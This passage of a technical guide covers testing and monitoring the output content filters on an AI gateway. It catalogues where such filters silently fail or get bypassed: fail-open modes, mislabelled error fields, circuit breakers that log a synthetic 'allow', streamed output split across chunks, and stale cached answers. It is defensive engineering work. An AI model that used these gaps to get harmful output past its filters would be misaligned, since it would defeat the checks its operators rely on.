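| TrustGuard (NeuralTrust) | Releases | A missing server address, which also makes it release |
| Vigil Guard (LiteLLM) | Returns an error | The optional fail-open mode |

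The names of failure modes can be misleading. Mend's *Error handling* describes a default called "fail-safe" in which a failed filter doesn't stop the request. Nokia's *Bypass modes*, written for network equipment, uses "fail to open" for dropping traffic, the reverse of the usual meaning. A setting may also have no effect, as with an old field in DefenseClaw that, according to Cisco's *Fail modes*, the software reads but does not enforce on responses. An engineer should therefore ask vendors what happens to the content when a check fails, then switch off the classifier to verify the answer.

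### Missing evidence of a failure

Software doesn't always record a failure where an operator would look for it. *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025) shows a response from Azure that contained unfiltered text. The error was in a field called `content_filter_result`, a name used in an older Microsoft guide. Microsoft's current guide tells developers to check `content_filter_results`, which was empty. An application that checked only the plural field would have treated the text as clean.

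The shop should check both fields, but requiring a positive verdict would be safer. Recent versions of Azure's interface return ratings with every answer, so the server can treat an answer without ratings as unchecked.

AISIX records the reason for a bypass in a field called `guardrail_bypassed_reason`. According to its documentation, an empty field doesn't prove that the filter scanned every byte. For example, if a batch response contains bytes that the gateway can't decode, the gateway scans what it can and records no bypass. If an operator has configured the gateway to release streams that outgrow the buffer, it releases them without recording a bypass, because this counts as the operator's choice. The field holds only the first reason, so it omits any later failure in the same request.

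Some tools record a verdict when no check took place. *Circuit Breaker* documents a tool that calls an outside scanning service. After repeated failures, the tool stops calling the service for a while and returns a synthetic "allow". If the log stores that "allow" like any other verdict, coverage appears to be 100% during an outage.

### Coverage tests: does the filter run?

A coverage test sends a marker, a harmless phrase that the output rules forbid, down each route. The shop could use "violet kiosk". A real model may not write the phrase, so the shop should use a stand-in, a small program that always returns the same answer containing the marker. The marker should not appear in the question, or an input filter may block the request before the output filter runs.

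Each test needs a control run with the rule switched off. If the marker doesn't reach the client in that run, its absence in the real test doesn't show that the rule works. The tester also has to confirm that the filter caused the block. By default, the filter in Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* returns status 400, the same code as for a malformed request, so a test with a typo could appear to pass. Kong's "verbose" mode is better for testing because it names the policy that blocked the content.

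A marker phrase tests only the filter that is set up to block it. If the gateway's word list blocks "violet kiosk", the classifier may never have run. To test the classifier's route, the tester can substitute a stand-in classifier that rejects only the marker and can be made to fail on demand. Sending one mild example that the real classifier is known to block then confirms that the real classifier is connected.

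| Test | What the tester does | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Every route | Sends the marker as whole text, streamed text, reasoning, a tool-call argument, a cached answer, a file, an image and speech | The marker arrives only in the control run |
| Miss, then hit | Asks the same question twice with the rule on | Both answers are blocked, and the cache has stored neither the marker nor a refusal |
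| Policy change | Caches the marker with the rule off, switches the rule on and asks again | The filter blocks the stored answer |
| Split marker | Divides the 12-character phrase at each of its 11 possible points, across both stream events and filter chunks | No part arrives under hold-back; under asynchronous filtering, the stream stops within its limit |
| Dead classifier | Makes the classifier unreachable, slow, throttled, faulty and unintelligible in turn, and sends a harmless answer | The service withholds or releases the answer as planned, and logs the cause |

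For the policy test, the tester needs proof that the answer came from the cache. AISIX marks semantic cache hits with a response header that gives the similarity score, according to *Headers and Error Codes*. In the dead-classifier test, the tester should send at least ten requests in a row, because a circuit breaker may open only after several failures (five in the sample settings in *Circuit Breaker*).

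With eight routes, this comes to 69 tests: eight controls, eight markers, two cache tests, 11 split markers and 40 failures. They can reveal gaps that the settings page doesn't show. Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, reported attaching a filter to a model deployment and trying to trigger every category through an agent that used that deployment, but the filter never triggered. One user's report doesn't establish the cause, but it is a reason for the shop to test the agent route separately from the model.

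### Accuracy tests: is the verdict right?

An accuracy test runs the real classifier on labelled samples and counts its errors. It needs many samples because a classifier can catch one violation and miss the next.

Suppose the filter catches all 300 violations in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If p is the miss rate and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The tester finds the highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time:

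(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials.

This bound applies only to the route tested, so eight routes need 8 × 300 = 2,400 trials. The 95% confidence also applies to each route separately. To be 95% confident that all eight bounds hold at once, the shop would need about 505 trials per route, or 4,040 in total.

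The shop can send the same 300 violations down every route, so it doesn't need 2,400 different samples. Reusing them also makes the routes easier to compare. If the filter catches a piece of heater advice in whole text but misses it in speech, the route probably caused the miss. The 300 samples must differ from one another, however, because 300 versions of one question about a fan heater count for little more than one trial.

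The shop's classifier misses 5% of violations, so it has almost no chance of passing this test. On 300 samples it would miss about 15, and the tester could conclude that the true miss rate is roughly between 3% and 8%. This estimate is still useful because a route with 40 misses would stand out.

Harmless samples need a separate test. To show that the filter stops no more than 0.1% of harmless answers, the shop needs to run about 3,000 of these answers through it with no false stops. The sample should include long answers, where false stops accumulate.

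A coverage test needs far fewer trials because the same settings and code nearly always produce the same result. If the software skips the filter on spoken answers, one marker reveals the gap, and repeating the test 300 times would add almost nothing.

The exception is a gap that appears only sometimes. If one of the shop's ten servers has old settings, each request has a 10% chance of reaching it, so the tester would need 29 requests for a 95% chance of finding it. Sending one marker directly to each server takes ten requests. Failures that occur only under heavy load are harder to reproduce, so the shop has to look for them in live traffic.

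### What to measure in production

The shop should calculate the share of deliveries without a verdict from its own count of deliveries, because the filter's error rate can leave out failures. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* explains that throttled requests count as neither invocations nor errors. If AWS throttled 7,000 of 70,000 checks, the error rate could still be zero, although a tenth of the answers had no verdict. AWS reports throttling separately, and the shop needs to monitor that figure too.

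For every delivery, the log should record when the filter gave its verdict and which version of the filter was used. MLflow, an open-source platform for running models, registers a new version whenever an operator saves an edited filter, so the log can store that version number. If a shop updates its filter at noon to ban advice about a recalled heater, the share of deliveries under the old version should fall to zero almost at once. If it falls gradually over a day, the service is delivering old cached responses until they expire, without checking them again.

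A count of bypasses is more useful when broken down by cause, because timeouts call for more capacity while unreadable content calls for a better decoder. Blocks need the same breakdown. For example, AISIX reports "blocked" both for policy violations and for answers it withholds because a check failed. According to API7, only the `error_type` label separates them. Without that label, an outage can look like a sudden rise in harmful answers.

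Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* warns that unsafe content "may appear briefly" before the stream stops, but does not say how much. The shop can log how many characters each stopped stream released after the violation and compare the largest count with its limit of 260.

**Block rates by route.** At the shop's assumed error rates, the filter blocks about 1.1% of the answers it checks. A route with that rate has a 4% chance of going 300 deliveries without a block, and 5,000 images and spoken answers a day should produce about 55 blocks. A day with none almost certainly means something is wrong. Cached answers should produce very few blocks except after a policy change, because the filter has already passed them once.

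The shop can also keep running the coverage test in production, using a test account that customers can't see. Sending one marker through each route every hour takes only 192 requests a day and would reveal most gaps within an hour.

To trace an answer, an auditor needs to connect its delivery with the filter's verdict. Databricks gives both records the same request number. But its log keeps the full text of blocked responses, so the shop should limit who can read it.

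### Monitor mode and staged rollout

Monitor mode logs violations without blocking them, so the shop can measure a new rule's false alarms before the rule affects customers. The existing rules stay in force during this time.

Some problems don't show up in monitor mode. AISIX never holds back a stream for a monitoring filter, so the shop can't measure how long customers will wait once the filter starts blocking. In Databricks, a filter that fails in log mode silently passes content, so a week without flags may mean the filter was down. A LiteLLM setting controls whether a monitoring filter still checks the response after the check on the question fails or flags something. Depending on that setting, the data may leave out the most suspicious conversations.

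AISIX may refuse a request if it can't read the body, even when every filter is in monitor mode, because the setting for failed checks still applies.

A reviewer can estimate the filter's precision by reading a random sample of 300 flagged answers. The monitoring log contains only what the filter caught, so the shop needs the labelled samples to find the miss rate.

*Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* (Lin, 2026) recommends setting in advance the conditions for leaving monitor mode, such as a reviewed false-positive rate, measured delays and a named owner for each exception. It suggests enforcing the rule for a small group first and expanding if nothing goes wrong.

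TrueFoundry offers a setting between audit and full enforcement called "Enforce But Ignore On Error". It blocks violations but fails open when a check errors, whereas full enforcement fails closed. The shop can use it to find out how often checks fail before those failures block customers. The setting should have an end date, though, so that failing open doesn't become the shop's permanent policy by default.

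For a new rule about heaters, the shop might monitor it for a week, then enforce it in 5% of conversations for two days, then in half, then in all. It should apply the rule to whole conversations rather than single answers, so that the assistant doesn't refuse a question and then answer it a minute later. It also needs a threshold for returning to the old rules, such as a doubling of the block rate.

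### Acceptance checklist

An auditor should ask for test results and logs rather than settings pages, and rerun a few randomly chosen tests in person.

| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The inventory lists every route | A dated list whose delivery counts add up to the total from the last server before the client |
| The filter can block on every route | Marker results for each route, with a control run and the matching log entry |
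| The filter catches split content | Results for all 11 ways of dividing the marker |
| Cached answers obey the current policy | A response marked as a cache hit before a rule change, and a block on the same answer afterwards |
| The service handles failures as planned | A signed decision for each route, and results for all five kinds of classifier failure |
| Every release without a verdict leaves a record | A day's deliveries minus enforceable verdicts, fully explained by bypass records and listed gaps |
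| Streams stop within their limit | The largest number of characters released after a violation, from tests and from live traffic |
| Accuracy is known for every route | Misses and false stops on labelled samples, with sample sizes, confidence bounds and the name of whoever labelled them |
| Old verdicts go out of use | Deliveries by policy version in the hour after the latest change |
| Monitoring filters don't count as coverage | A list of filters with their modes, owners and dates for leaving monitor mode |
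| Withdrawn content stays withdrawn | Failed attempts to retrieve a withdrawn test answer from the history, the cache and a shared link |
| Tests follow every change | Test dates later than the latest change to the gateway, model, classifier or policy |
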